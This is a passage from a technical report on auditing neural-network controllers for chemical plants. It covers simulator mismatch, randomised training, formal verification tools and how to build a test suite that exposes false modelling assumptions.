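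The researchers also measured how sensitive the motion was to each of 12 model parameters. Without a controller, the parameters missing from the simplified model seemed to matter little. But cart damping, one of the missing parameters, ranked fifth in importance under the weaker network and ninth under the better one. The researchers suspect that leaving it out was a main cause of the failures. A parameter that is safe to ignore under one controller may be critical under another, so engineers should repeat the sensitivity analysis with the exact network they intend to use.

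This experiment shows that a controller can score well in a wrong simulator and then fail on the equipment. It does not show whether the network exploited the simulator's errors or was simply fragile, and with only one trained network per model, part of the difference could be luck. A direct test for exploitation would compare the simulator's error along the trained network's paths with its error along a conventional controller's paths. If the error is larger on the network's paths and overstates performance more there, the network has probably learned to rely on it.

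### Measuring the mismatch

No simulator matches its plant exactly, so engineers have developed several ways to put a number on the difference and allow for it. The statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 2001 to include the difference in the model as a separate term:

measurement = ρ·η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here η is the simulator's output for conditions x and parameters θ, ρ is a scale factor, and ε is measurement error. The discrepancy δ is the part of the plant's behaviour that the simulator cannot reproduce for any value of θ. The method estimates θ and δ together from plant data and gives an uncertainty for each. Without δ, the fit would adjust θ to compensate for every flaw in the simulator's equations.

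Data often cannot separate a wrong parameter from an effect missing from the model. Suppose the reactor needs coolant at 294.4 K to hold 350 K, but the simulator predicts 300 K. UA may have fallen to 45,000 J/(min K), or it may still be 50,000 while something outside the model adds 278,000 J/min of heat. The spare cooling is 425,000 J/min in the first case and 472,000 in the second, but data from a single operating point fit both. Tests at other feed temperatures or independent knowledge of UA can help to decide between them. In conditions with no plant data, the estimate of δ usually returns towards zero while its uncertainty grows. An auditor who looks only at the corrected prediction will miss this, so the uncertainty has to appear beside it.

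For control, engineers often define the mismatch at each time step. In *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026) write it as Δ, the real next state minus the one a simple linear model predicts. If Δ has a known upper limit, so does its effect on the plant. In the simple process y(next) = 0.7y + Δ, with Δ always between −0.3 and 0.3, the deviation y can settle no further from zero than 0.3/(1 − 0.7) = 1.0. Yonezawa and colleagues derive a limit of this kind for their whole system, but they assume the bound on Δ, arguing that it holds within the operating region. Errors in a plant's parameters make Δ grow as the plant moves away from its normal state, so the bound depends on the plant staying in that region.

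Reachset conformance derives the bound from recorded tests. Engineers add an unknown disturbance to the model at each step, compute every response the model could produce, and widen the disturbance's allowed range until this set contains every recorded plant response. A safety claim that holds for the whole set then covers all recorded behaviour. One strange test can widen the set so much that no useful safety claim holds for all of it. This gives developers a reason to delete such tests, so an auditor's request for deleted data should include them.

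The method tests the simulator only on the kinds of action that appear in the records. The false model 0.9y + 0.2u fitted the operators' records, so it would pass this check without any widening, but an audit using it would still wrongly approve the weak correction u = −0.2y.

Engineers can also use statistics to bound the difference between simulator and plant directly. They run the plant several times with the controller, repeat each run in the simulator from the same starting state and with the same measured disturbances, and record the largest temperature difference in each pair as that run's gap. If future runs arise in the same way as the tests, the probability that the next run's gap is no larger than the largest gap in n tests is at least n/(n + 1), which is 95 percent for 19 tests. If the largest gap was 1.5 K, a simulated run that stays below 353.5 K implies, at that level of confidence,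 that the matching plant run stays below 355 K.

A 5 percent chance of a larger gap is far too high when the result could be a runaway, and reducing it to 0.1 percent would take 999 tests. The bound also holds only if the plant and its controller stay the same, and DEPLOY-RL's guarantees have similar conditions. If developers retrain the network after the tests, it will visit different states, and the gaps measured earlier will not be a reliable guide to the gaps there. The tests also require running the final controller on the real plant, which the owner has not yet approved, so the first tests usually have to come from a pilot plant or closely supervised operation.

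### Training on a range of simulated plants

Another approach, called domain randomisation, is to train the network on many versions of the plant so that it does not depend on one set of parameter values. At the start of each episode, the training program draws the uncertain parameters at random from chosen ranges and keeps them fixed until the episode ends.

The ranges are assumptions, and they can be too narrow or too wide. If the simulated UA varies between 45,000 and 50,000 J/(min K), the network isn't trained on jackets in worse condition. If the range extends beyond a 23 percent loss, the most that any controller can tolerate, some of the simulated reactors are impossible to hold, and the network may learn to limit the damage by acting cautiously everywhere. Keeping the parameters fixed within an episode also leaves out changes such as a coolant pump failing halfway through.

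Training on a range of parameter values normally maximises the average score over all the simulated plants. Suppose a strategy gains 1 point in nine simulated plants out of ten and loses 5 points in the tenth. Its average is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points, so training would favour it over a strategy that scores zero in every plant. But the owner has only one plant, and if it resembles the tenth, the strategy will do badly there despite its good average. An auditor should ask for the worst results and the parameter values that produced them.

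Yonezawa and colleagues tested randomised training on a bench that reproduces a car's powertrain, where a sudden change in driving force makes the shafts vibrate. Backlash, a small gap in the gears that knocks as it opens and closes, adds to the vibration. The training program varied six parameters by up to 50 percent in either direction: two masses, three damping coefficients and the width of the gap. The researchers compared a conventional controller, a network acting alone, and a combination in which the network added a limited correction to the conventional controller's command. They trained five networks for each of the two designs that use one, and transferred them to the bench without further adjustment. The figures are tracking errors, averaged over the five networks for those two designs. Lower is better, and only figures in the same column are comparable.

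| Controller | Simulation, nominal model | Simulation, extreme parameter combinations | Bench, normal gap | Bench, gap 50 percent wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.589 | 1.670 | 0.263 | 0.369 |
| Network alone | 0.979 | 1.478 | 0.400 | 0.546 |
| Both together | 0.796 | 1.091 | 0.234 | 0.361 |

When the model was exact, the combination's error was about 35 percent larger than the conventional controller's. But it did much better at the extremes and had the lowest error on the bench, though there it beat the conventional controller by 11 percent in one test and only 2 percent in the other. The result for the network alone is the most useful to an auditor. The network beat the conventional controller across the simulated extremes, but its errors on the real bench were about 50 percent larger than the conventional controller's.

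Yonezawa and colleagues think the remaining errors came partly from extra motor friction and nonlinear springs, which the training simulator did not include. Randomising six parameters did not protect against effects that none of the six represents. They also suspect that their ranges were too wide, because the networks were over-cautious. In the bench tests they deliberately varied only the gap, so the tests do not confirm the result for the extreme combinations of mass and damping.

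All four ways of dealing with mismatch need something from the real plant:

| Method | What the plant has to supply | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy term | Responses measured across the operating envelope, and independent knowledge of some parameters | The correction also holds between and beyond the measured conditions |
| Reachset conformance | Complete responses with the inputs that caused them, including the kinds of action the network will take | Future responses stay within the recorded spread |
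| Statistical bound on the gap | Repeated runs with the final controller, chosen in the way that future runs will arise | The plant and its use do not change after the tests |
| Randomised training | Measurements that justify the range of each parameter | The real values lie within the ranges, and the omitted effects are small |

### Simulators in daily operation

Some plants now use simulation results to choose operating conditions. Evonik, a German chemical company, described in November 2026 how its Oxeno business does this in Marl and Antwerp. Its engineers built a simulation from physical equations and measured material properties, then validated it against operating data. They simulated more than a million operating scenarios and used the results to train grey-box models, which combine physical knowledge with trained components. These models recommend operating conditions within seconds,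 and operators decide whether to follow the advice.

The million scenarios can make the fast model's error relative to the simulation very small, but they don't reduce the simulation's own error relative to the plant. If the fast model is within 0.1 percent of the simulation and the simulation is 2 percent away from the plant, the recommendation may be wrong by 2.1 percent, and another million scenarios would hardly change that. An auditor should ask for the two errors separately.

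The validation data also need to include the conditions that the models recommend. Evonik says that such plants often run with a safety margin on product quality, which uses extra energy, and that its models find operating points that better balance quality and energy use. These points may be closer to the quality limit than most of the plant's past operation. A simulation error there could make a point look efficient when the product would fail its specification.

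In the distillation of 1-butene, a raw material for other chemicals, daily steam use fell by an average of 6 percent after operators received a dashboard with the recommendations in late 2024. Product quality stayed within its limits, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, which cites a paper by Evonik's researchers. This is encouraging evidence from a working plant, but it comes from the company itself, and a before-and-after comparison could also reflect changes in feed or production. Chemical Processing adds that Evonik is developing a way to send the results to the plant's control systems automatically. Operators would then no longer review each recommendation, so an error in the simulation could affect the column directly.

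A simulator can also help in choosing a response during an emergency. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, tested this use with large reasoning models, which are language models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. The tests used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant with 41 measurements. When an alarm sounded, and at regular intervals, the reasoning model received a summary of the plant's state. It could try out an action in a separate simulator before proposing one, such as a new setpoint or a cut in production, but it could not move valves directly. A checking program compared each proposal with fixed limits and, for setpoint changes and reconfigurations, simulated the next six hours with and without the proposed change.

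The basic controllers kept the plant within its limits in 24 of 39 episodes. With Claude Sonnet 5 supervising them at high reasoning effort, that rose to all 39. A conventional controller with two additional protective functions also succeeded in all 39, as did a simple table of rules that could activate the same functions. The table identified the cause in only 2 of the 15 dangerous episodes, while Claude identified it in all 15. Much of the success in keeping the plant within its limits therefore came from protective functions that engineers had built in advance.

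Across four configurations of three reasoning models, 3 of 156 episodes ended with the plant shutting down on a safety limit. In one, Sonnet 5 at low effort misdiagnosed a feed imbalance as a sticking valve, and a vessel overfilled after 11.6 hours. In another, GLM-5.2 intervened in a disturbance that would have corrected itself, and its changes drained the same vessel after 16.5 hours. In the third, GLM-5.2 identified the right cause, then switched to a wrong one and acted on it.

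The simulator contributed to the longer failures because it did not include the actual disturbance, so it could predict that an action was safe even if the action later helped shut the plant down. The checking program also checked each action separately and only six hours ahead, while the failures built up over longer periods from actions that were individually acceptable. Simulating further ahead would not fully solve this, since the predictions would still leave out the disturbance.

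Alhazmi repeated the 39 high-effort episodes without the six-hour check, and then without any checks, and the plant stayed within its limits every time. The six-hour check had never rejected a proposal in the original run, so these episodes don't show how well it would stop a dangerous action. The plant was also a simulation, and the study does not measure how the system would cope with a real plant that differs from its simulator in other ways. An auditor can ask for a log that pairs each accepted action's predicted effect with what the plant did over the following hours. If the difference keeps growing, the simulator no longer describes the plant, even if every new proposal still passes the check.

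## Proving properties of the controller mathematically

A simulation run follows one path from one starting state, while a mathematical proof covers every state in a stated range, including states that nobody thought to simulate. But the proof shows only that the property somebody wrote down holds, so an auditor has to check what that property was.

Some properties concern the network alone, such as "for every reactor temperature between 345 and 355 K, the coolant command is between 285 and 315 K". A network that always commanded 300 K would have this property, but the stirred-tank reactor would still run away. Proving that the reactor temperature always stays between 345 and 355 K takes equations for the plant as well as the network, because this is a property of the closed loop. Mitsch points out in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that tools for checking a network in isolation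 can handle large networks but cannot provide guarantees about the whole system.

### Bounding a network's output

Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. A tiny network with two of them is

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 2. As x goes from 0 to 1, y rises from 0 to 1, and after that it stays at 1. The true range of y is therefore 0 to 1.

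The method of bounding y that needs the least computation tracks only the lowest and highest value of each term. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These limits are correct but too wide. For y to reach −1, x would have to be 0 in the first term and 2 in the second.

Splitting the range at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, helps with the left half. There the second term is zero and y = x, which gives 0 to 1. In the right half, plain intervals still give 0 to 2. But if the program keeps the terms as formulas, they simplify to y = x − (x − 1) = 1. Together, the two halves give the true range, 0 to 1.

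Branch and bound applies this procedure to whole networks. The program bounds the output over the full input range, and if the bounds satisfy the requirement, the proof is finished. Otherwise it splits the range and bounds each part. It stops when every part passes, when it finds an actual input that breaks the requirement, or when time runs out. In the worst case, each ReLU unit doubles the number of parts, so 32 units could produce about 4.3 billion parts. However, most units stay either on or off throughout a small input range and need no split.

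The tool alpha-beta-CROWN avoids many splits by using straight lines as bounds. For x between 0 and 2, ReLU(x − 1) is at most x/2 and at least α(x − 1), for any α between 0 and 1. Since y = x − ReLU(x − 1), y is at least x/2, and therefore at least 0, and at most x − α(x − 1). This upper bound is 2 with α = 0 but exactly 1 with α = 1, without any split. The tool adjusts such slopes automatically, and its beta part includes the effect of each split in the bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. The tool also accepts formulas that combine a network with plant equations.

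Alpha-beta-CROWN came first among 13 tools in the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verification. Under the rules described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, and the time limits for all the problems in one benchmark could total at most six hours. The organisers usually did not know the right answers in advance, so if tools disagreed, the tool that reported a violation had to produce an input that caused it. An auditor can settle a disagreement between two tools in the same way.

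The best tools have proved properties of networks with tens of thousands of ReLU units, as Fink and colleagues report. Networks for plant control are often far smaller, so their size rarely prevents a proof.

Rounding is a less obvious problem, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, whereas the computer that runs the network rounds every result. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed a small tolerance when checking violations, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran every claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment and put those that needed a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate class. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the result in borderline cases can still depend on how a computer executes the network. An auditor should therefore ask for a proof with some margin and check the closest cases on the plant's own hardware.

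### The cooling towers at CERN

*Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2023) checked a network intended for cooling towers at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The network imitates an MPC and runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer. Its inputs are three temperatures, and its outputs are a fan speed and one of three modes. Ventilation sprays the water with the fan running, showering sprays it with the fan off, and bypass skips the spray. The network has four hidden layers of eight neurons each.

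| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Some combination of temperatures leads to each mode | Inputs found, as intended |
| Some combination leads to each of four ranges of fan speed | Inputs found, as intended |
| In ventilation mode, the fan runs at 60 to 100 percent | Violated |
| If all temperatures rise, the mode stays at ventilation | Violated |
| The calculation of the mode never overflows | No violation found |
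| A slight change in the inputs does not change the mode | Violated, which shows where the borders between modes lie |

The researchers confirmed the fan-speed violation by entering the three temperatures from the counterexample into a simulator of the PLC, where the network made the same mistake. A line of conventional code that raised the fan speed to 60 percent in ventilation mode would remove this fault without retraining. Some of the other violations need interpretation. A network that chooses between modes must switch at some temperatures, so an engineer has to decide whether those temperatures are sensible.

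The tool determined which properties the researchers could check. A specialised network verifier, nnenum, checked each property in less than a second, but it could not represent the layer that chooses the mode and accepted only one output. The researchers had to remove that layer and split the network in two, which ruled out any property involving both mode and fan speed. CERN's PLCverif checks the PLC program itself and could express all six properties, but it took 41 minutes on the fan-speed rule.

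Trying every combination of temperatures to one decimal place, 273,921 in all, took less than five minutes. At the same rate, adding a fourth input with 100 possible values would extend this to eight hours, and adding a fifth input of the same size would extend it to over a month.

None of the six properties concerns the resulting water temperature, so a network that satisfies them all could still let the water get too warm. The temperatures in a counterexample might also never occur together in a real tower. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left the closed loop to future work. The network was a preliminary version, and according to CERN's slide deck *BE ICS activities*, it was not yet in use.

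### Reachable sets

One way to prove a closed-loop property is to calculate every state the plant could reach. A program starts with a box of possible states and bounds the commands the network could give from them. It then uses the plant equations to find a new box that contains every possible next state, and repeats this for each control step. If no box touches the unsafe region, and the plant can't enter that region between steps, the modelled plant is safe for the period covered.

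The boxes are usually larger than the true sets, and the excess can grow quickly. In the earlier process y(next) = 1.2y + 0.5u, with the correction u = −y and y starting anywhere between −1 and 1, the deviation shrinks by 30 percent a step, so after five steps it is within 0.17 of zero. A program that tracks only ranges does not account for how u depends on y, so its box grows by 70 percent a step and after five steps extends to 14.2 on either side of zero.

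If the program keeps the formula 0.7y instead, the box after one step fits inside the starting box. The same argument then applies to every later step, so the proof holds for unlimited time. On harder problems the boxes may never fit inside earlier ones, and Mitsch writes that in practice their growth limits guarantees to seconds.

ARCH-COMP is the corresponding annual competition for closed loops. In 2026 it applied four tools to 12 benchmarks, according to Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. Three of the benchmarks show the typical scale:

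| Benchmark | Plant variables | Network | Period to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | Five layers of 20 neurons | 5 s, or 50 control steps |
| Cart steadied by a rotating weight | 4 | Three hidden layers | 20 s, or 20 steps |
| Simple car steering to a target | 4 | One hidden layer of 500 neurons | 10 s, or 50 steps |

The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) recorded speed-ups of up to a factor of ten for verification tools that had taken part before. But the benchmarks cover only small ranges of initial conditions. In the cruise-control benchmark, each car's initial speed varies by less than 1 percent.

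A proof that covers only 20 seconds of operation would be almost useless for the stirred-tank reactor. A runaway from 351 K takes about 25 seconds to reach the limit, so even a network that never adjusted the coolant could pass. The benchmarks are more encouraging when counted in control steps, because 50 steps of six seconds would cover five minutes. That is long enough to expose a runaway but far too short to include fouling.

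An auditor should also check how the tool treats time. One of the four, immrax, assumes that the network acts continuously, but the benchmarks specify that it updates its command at fixed intervals. A proof from immrax would not cover what happens between updates.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A Lyapunov function can prove that a plant returns to its setpoint without following the plant step by step. The function calculates a number V from the plant's state. V must be zero at the setpoint, positive everywhere else, and lower after every control step. For the simple process, V = y² works because each step multiplies y by 0.7 and therefore V by 0.49.

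The same calculation works if the correction has an effect b instead of 0.5. Each step then multiplies y by 1.2 − b, and V still falls as long as b is above 0.2, so the proof holds until the valve has lost 60 percent of its effect. Disturbances weaken the conclusion. The mismatch of up to 0.3 a step considered earlier can leave y anywhere within 1.0 of zero, so the proof guarantees a return only to that range, not to the setpoint.

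Engineers often check the conditions over a box of states. Even if V falls everywhere in the box, a plant that starts near a corner might leave the box and enter unchecked states. The proof therefore covers only starting states inside a contour of V that fits within the box. Li, Zhong and colleagues also allow a small tolerance near the setpoint, where V has almost no room to fall, so behaviour very close to the setpoint needs a separate argument.

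A barrier function proves that the plant never crosses a boundary into an unsafe state. The function must be negative in every permitted starting state, positive in every unsafe state, and decreasing over time wherever it equals zero. Its value would have to rise through zero before the plant became unsafe, and the third condition prevents that. The proof doesn't show that the plant reaches a steady state. A temperature, for example, could swing between its limits forever.

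Finding a suitable function is usually harder than checking it. Researchers often train a second network to serve as the function and use a verifier to check it. Fink and colleagues describe constructing valid functions for large nonlinear networks as an open research problem.

### A barrier around the stirred-tank reactor

The reactor is simple enough to prove safe by hand. Take a box from 348 to 352 K and from 0.46 to 0.54 mol/L, and use the two balances to check each of its four walls:

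- At 0.54 mol/L, the reaction and the outflow remove A faster than the feed supplies it, at every temperature in the box.
- At 0.46 mol/L, the feed supplies A faster than the reaction and the outflow remove it.
- At 352 K, the temperature falls at every concentration in the box if the coolant is below 290.7 K.
- At 348 K, the temperature rises at every concentration in the box if the coolant is above 307.2 K.

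The conditions at the two concentration walls hold whatever the controller does. The conditions at the temperature walls now depend only on the network, so a network verifier can check them. For example, a network that lowered the coolant temperature by 5 K for every kelvin the reactor temperature rose would command 290 K at 352 K and 310 K at 348 K. It would pass the check, and the modelled reactor would stay in the box indefinitely.

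The 2 K rule fails this check because it commands 296 K at 352 K. Under this rule, a reactor starting from the hottest and most concentrated corner of the box warms to about 354.4 K before cooling again, which takes it outside the box but not above the 355 K limit. A proof can therefore fail just because the engineers chose the wrong box.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a general method of this type, called VerSAILLE. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are permitted in each state. Engineers first use a theorem prover to prove that a system following the envelope stays safe for unlimited time. Software then turns the envelope into a condition on the network's inputs and outputs. If a network verifier proves that the network meets this condition in every relevant state,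 the system also stays safe for unlimited time when the network controls it.

The method needs an envelope that has already been proved safe. The conditions it produces tend to contain products and powers of variables, which ordinary network verifiers cannot handle, so Teuber and colleagues wrote a second program to break these conditions into simpler ones. Their software supports ReLU networks. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, it proved safety with no time limit in some scenarios and listed the unsafe regions in others.

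A proof that covers unlimited time can still be weaker in other respects. VerSAILLE's cruise-control example has no time limit, but it assumes that the car in front always drives at constant speed. In the ARCH-COMP version, the car in front brakes suddenly, but the proof has to cover only five seconds. An owner who read only "proved safe" would not know which of these results the proof established.

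### What the reactor proof leaves unproved

The proof for the reactor is correct, but it depends on conditions that no calculation about the network can establish. The tolerances below are for the network with 5 K of correction per kelvin, with one condition changed at a time.

| Assumption | What the proof takes for granted | When the proof fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plant equations | Perfect mixing, constant volume, no side reaction, and a UA of 50,000 J/(min K) | UA is more than about 1 percent lower |
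| Disturbance bounds | The feed stays at 1 mol/L and 350 K | Feed concentration rises by 0.8 percent, or feed temperature by 1.5 K |
| Sensing | The network receives the true temperature | The thermometer reads about 0.14 K low |
| Actuation | The coolant has exactly the commanded temperature | The coolant is about 0.7 K too warm |
| Timing | The network and the coolant respond immediately | Any delay needs a new proof |
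| Starting states | The reactor starts inside the box | Start-up, or any disturbance that pushes the reactor out of the box |
| Program | The PLC runs the same weights, with negligible rounding | Somebody retrains the network or makes an error in transferring it |

The timing assumption could hide a serious fault. A network might command 300 K when the reactor is just below 352 K and switch to 290 K only at 352 K. It would meet both conditions, but with a command every six seconds, the reactor could reach about 354.5 K before the switch.

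These tolerances are the errors within which the proof holds, and the reactor itself may cope with larger ones. Still, a working plant needs a proof that tolerates more than a 1 percent loss of UA from fouling. A network that commanded the coldest permitted coolant, 285 K, at a reactor temperature of 352 K could keep the proof valid up to a loss of 8.5 percent. The register allows a loss of 10 percent, so even this network would run without a valid proof at losses between 8.5 and 10 percent. An auditor would find this gap only by comparing the proof with the register.

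Developers can make a proof more tolerant by replacing fixed values with ranges. To cover every UA from 47,000 to 50,000 J/(min K), the network must command coolant below 286.8 K at the upper wall. Widening the box to 0.58 mol/L lets the feed concentration rise by 8 percent, but the coolant command must then be below 286.1 K even with a clean jacket. Covering both variations would require coolant at about 282 K, which the plant cannot supply. The owner would have to control the feed more tightly, clean the jacket more often or install a cooling system that can supply colder coolant.

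### When verification fails

Verification can find faults in controllers that perform well on average. In a lane-keeping study for automated driving, researchers falsified three neural controllers within minutes, although such controllers can match an MPC in normal performance. Their method used the measured path ahead to anticipate disturbances, which reduced false alarms by excluding disturbances that a real road would not produce.

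Repairing a controller often requires changing a command earlier than the last unsafe one. Once the reactor reaches 356 K, for example, even coolant at 285 K cannot stop the runaway. Retraining can change the earlier command, but it may also change commands that were safe.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method for repairing controllers that divide the plant's states into cells and use one fixed action in each. It calculates reachable sets until one touches the unsafe region, then looks for a different action for the cell responsible. If no action works there, it goes back a step and tries again. Finally, it combines the changes so that every cell has a single action, and repeats the verification. The actions in all other cells stay the same.

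On a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. Given the states that make a collision unavoidable, it took about 2 seconds and changed 8 percent of the cells. Retraining controllers of the same type on the verifier's counterexamples took 25 seconds and changed 97 percent. Without that information about the states, ReachECO took 19 seconds, and the retraining method used for comparison never produced a controller that passed.

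Another controller, which steered a simulated car, had no failures in 1,000 test runs, but verification found a possible violation after three control steps. ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of which the test runs almost never entered. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the violation was real but rare, or appeared only because the calculated sets were too large.

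The method has been tested on systems with few variables and one class of controller, so it may not work for an ordinary network on a large plant. A repaired controller also needs its closed-loop tests repeated because, although most cells are unchanged, a new action in one cell can send the plant into cells it seldom visited before.

### Does a proof only move the doubt?

Supporters of proof can point to the car controller with 1,000 clean runs. Sampling can miss a small dangerous region, whereas a proof must cover every state in its range. A proof also requires engineers to state their assumptions precisely, and a failed proof often produces a specific case that they can try in a simulator. Once the equations are in place, repeating the check for a retrained network can take little work.

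The main objection is that a proof replaces doubt about the network with doubt about the model. In the formula that links assumptions to guarantees, the proof establishes only the guarantee about the model. For example, *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) calculates safe sets for a vehicle, using a neural network trained on simple vehicle equations to predict its motion. It leaves the mismatch between model and vehicle to future work. The sets are safe for the trained model, but may not be safe for a real car that moves differently.

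Some doubt also remains about the proof itself. Mitsch notes that closed-loop tools contain a lot of code that must be correct for their results to be valid. Fink and colleagues warn that safety engineers, control engineers and proof specialists use different languages, which leads to misunderstandings when they turn a requirement into a formula. For example, "the temperature stays below 355 K" might become a formula that applies only at the control steps and permits a higher temperature between them.

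Moving the doubt from the network to the plant model can still be useful, because engineers can measure UA, thermometer error and coolant delay more easily than they can judge thousands of network weights. Methods for measuring model mismatch can supply the ranges that a proof should cover. But a proof does not cover effects missing from its equations, such as a side reaction that begins at 353 K, and a verifier would report success whether or not that reaction exists.

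## Building a test suite that can expose a false assumption

The proof for the stirred-tank reactor stops being valid when UA falls by about 1 percent, but fouling will lower UA by more than that while the plant is running. Engineers can simulate the controller at any UA, so they usually rely on tests to find out how it behaves where no proof applies.

A test suite depends on assumptions too. Its designers choose a range for each condition, how often each condition occurs, the rule for passing, and the simulator that stands in for the plant. A controller trained with the same choices can pass every test even if the assumptions behind those choices are false.

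### What a test suite takes for granted

Suppose a suite contains 1,000 runs, each with UA within 10 percent of its clean value of 50,000 J/(min K). The table shows where two conventional controllers settle when nothing else disturbs the reactor. One is the 2 K rule, and the other uses integral action to adjust the coolant temperature until the reactor holds at 350 K.

| Change in UA | Reactor temperature under the 2 K rule | Coolant temperature needed to hold 350 K |
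|---|---|---|
| 10 percent higher | 347.5 K | 304.5 K |
| None | 350.0 K | 300.0 K |
| 10 percent lower | 353.5 K | 294.4 K |
| 13 percent lower | 355 K, the limit | 292.5 K |
| 23 percent lower | Over the limit | 285.1 K, almost the coldest permitted |

Both controllers pass all 1,000 runs. The 2 K rule fails at a loss of 13 percent and the other controller at 23 percent, but no run in the suite can distinguish them, and neither could a million more runs in the same range.

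Recording how close each run came to a limit would give some warning. Under the 2 K rule, the margin to 355 K shrinks from 5 K with a clean jacket to 1.5 K at a 10 percent loss. Under integral action, the only warning is in the coolant, whose margin to the 285 K limit shrinks from 15 K to 9.4 K. A suite therefore needs to record the margins on both the controller's output and the temperature.

Published tests often stay inside the training range. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) tested a controller that combines a network with PID parts against sudden, unmeasured changes in feed concentration. These changes all fell between those used in training, yet the paper concludes that the PID parts make the controller robust to unmodelled disturbances. PID feedback may well help with such disturbances, but these tests cannot show it. The timing of changes can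 be just as limited. In a training exercise by Bloor and colleagues, the feed temperature always changed after 20 steps and returned to its original value after 40. A test suite that copied this pattern would never include a lasting change.

An average test result depends on how often each condition is assumed to occur. Suppose a controller fails only when the jacket is fouled and the feed is warm. If 1 percent of the test runs combine the two, the controller scores 99 percent. But the plant may spend the last month before each yearly cleaning in that condition, which would expose it to the failure about 8 percent of the time.

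A pass rule can also overlook failures. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu et al., 2021) compares conventional and learned controllers on nine simulated systems, including a chemical reactor. Its hard safety requirement for the reactor limits the control error to 0.5, but only between times 25 and 30 of each run. This may suit a reactor that is moving to a new operating point. On the stirred-tank reactor, a similar rule would pass a run that exceeded 355 K and recovered before time 25. The rule also has to check the simulated reactor's true temperature. If the thermometer read 6 K low, integral action would hold the reactor at 356 K, and a rule that checked the reading would pass the run.

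If a controller is trained and tested on the same simulator, one wrong value in the simulator affects both, which is a common-cause weakness. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) reviewed 83 papers published between 2011 and 2018. None focused on defence against common-cause failure or on a precisely defined test configuration.

### Deriving tests from the assumption register

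An auditor can write at least two tests for each entry in the assumption register, one within the tolerance and one clearly beyond it. The examples below are for a controller with integral action.

| Assumption | Test the controller must pass | Test that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| UA is at least 45,000 J/(min K) | 10 percent loss of heat transfer | 25 percent loss |
| The cooling system can supply 285 K | 10 percent loss, with no coolant below 290 K | 10 percent loss, with no coolant below 296 K |
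| The thermometer is accurate | Reading 1 K low | Reading 6 K low |
| The feed cannot arrive at double strength | 10 percent loss and a sudden rise of 2 K | The same, plus a sudden rise of 0.1 mol/L |

The tests in the last column check the simulator and the pass rule. No permitted coolant temperature can hold 350 K at a 25 percent loss, so if the controller appears to pass, the simulator is probably not applying the UA setting or the pass rule is wrong. These runs also show how a failure develops and whether the assumption monitor would signal fouling early enough during operation.

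Once one test passes and another fails, an engineer can find the controller's tolerance by repeatedly testing the midpoint between them. From a pass at 10 percent and a failure at 25 percent, five more runs narrow it down to within half a percentage point, as long as a controller that fails at one loss also fails at every larger one. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) automates the search when several conditions can change. An outer search proposes a deviation from the assumed plant, and an inner search looks for the worst run on the altered plant. The outer search then looks for smaller deviations that still cause a failure. If it finds one smaller than the tolerance in the register, that entry is wrong.

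The last row of the table shows why tests have to combine faults. The reactor can survive a 10 percent loss of heat transfer, or a sudden rise of 2 K and 0.1 mol/L with a clean jacket, but not the two together. Testing every combination is impractical, since 12 assumptions with three levels each give 531,441 of them. But about 15 well-chosen runs can include every pair of levels, and engineers can add larger combinations that have a common cause. For example, a hot day could cause both warm feed and an overloaded chiller.

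Some of the tests should run on a second plant model, built by people who did not build the training simulator. This second team should take its parameter values from plant measurements rather than from the simulator's files. If both teams copied UA (the heat-transfer coefficient times the area) from the same data sheet, both models could have the same wrong value. If a test passes on one model and fails on the other, a step test on the plant may show which model is closer.

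Auditors can still run such tests if a vendor refuses to reveal a controller's code. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe how suppliers can compile their models into files that hide the code but share a standard interface. A coordinating program passes values between the files at fixed times. An auditor could connect the vendor's controller to another team's plant model, then repeat the tests when a new version of the controller arrives. The interval between exchanges has to suit the plant. If values are exchanged every ten seconds, a controller might not receive the first sign of a 25-second runaway until almost ten seconds after it began.

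The auditor should also keep some tests hidden from the developers. A network that fails in 2 percent of scenarios has a 13 percent chance of passing 100 random tests. If developers train 20 such networks, and the networks fail in different scenarios, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one passes. The developers could submit that network in good faith. A hidden set of 100 new tests would expose it 87 percent of the time. Once developers learn which hidden tests a controller failed, the auditor needs new tests, because they may tune the next version to pass the old ones.

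### Falsification

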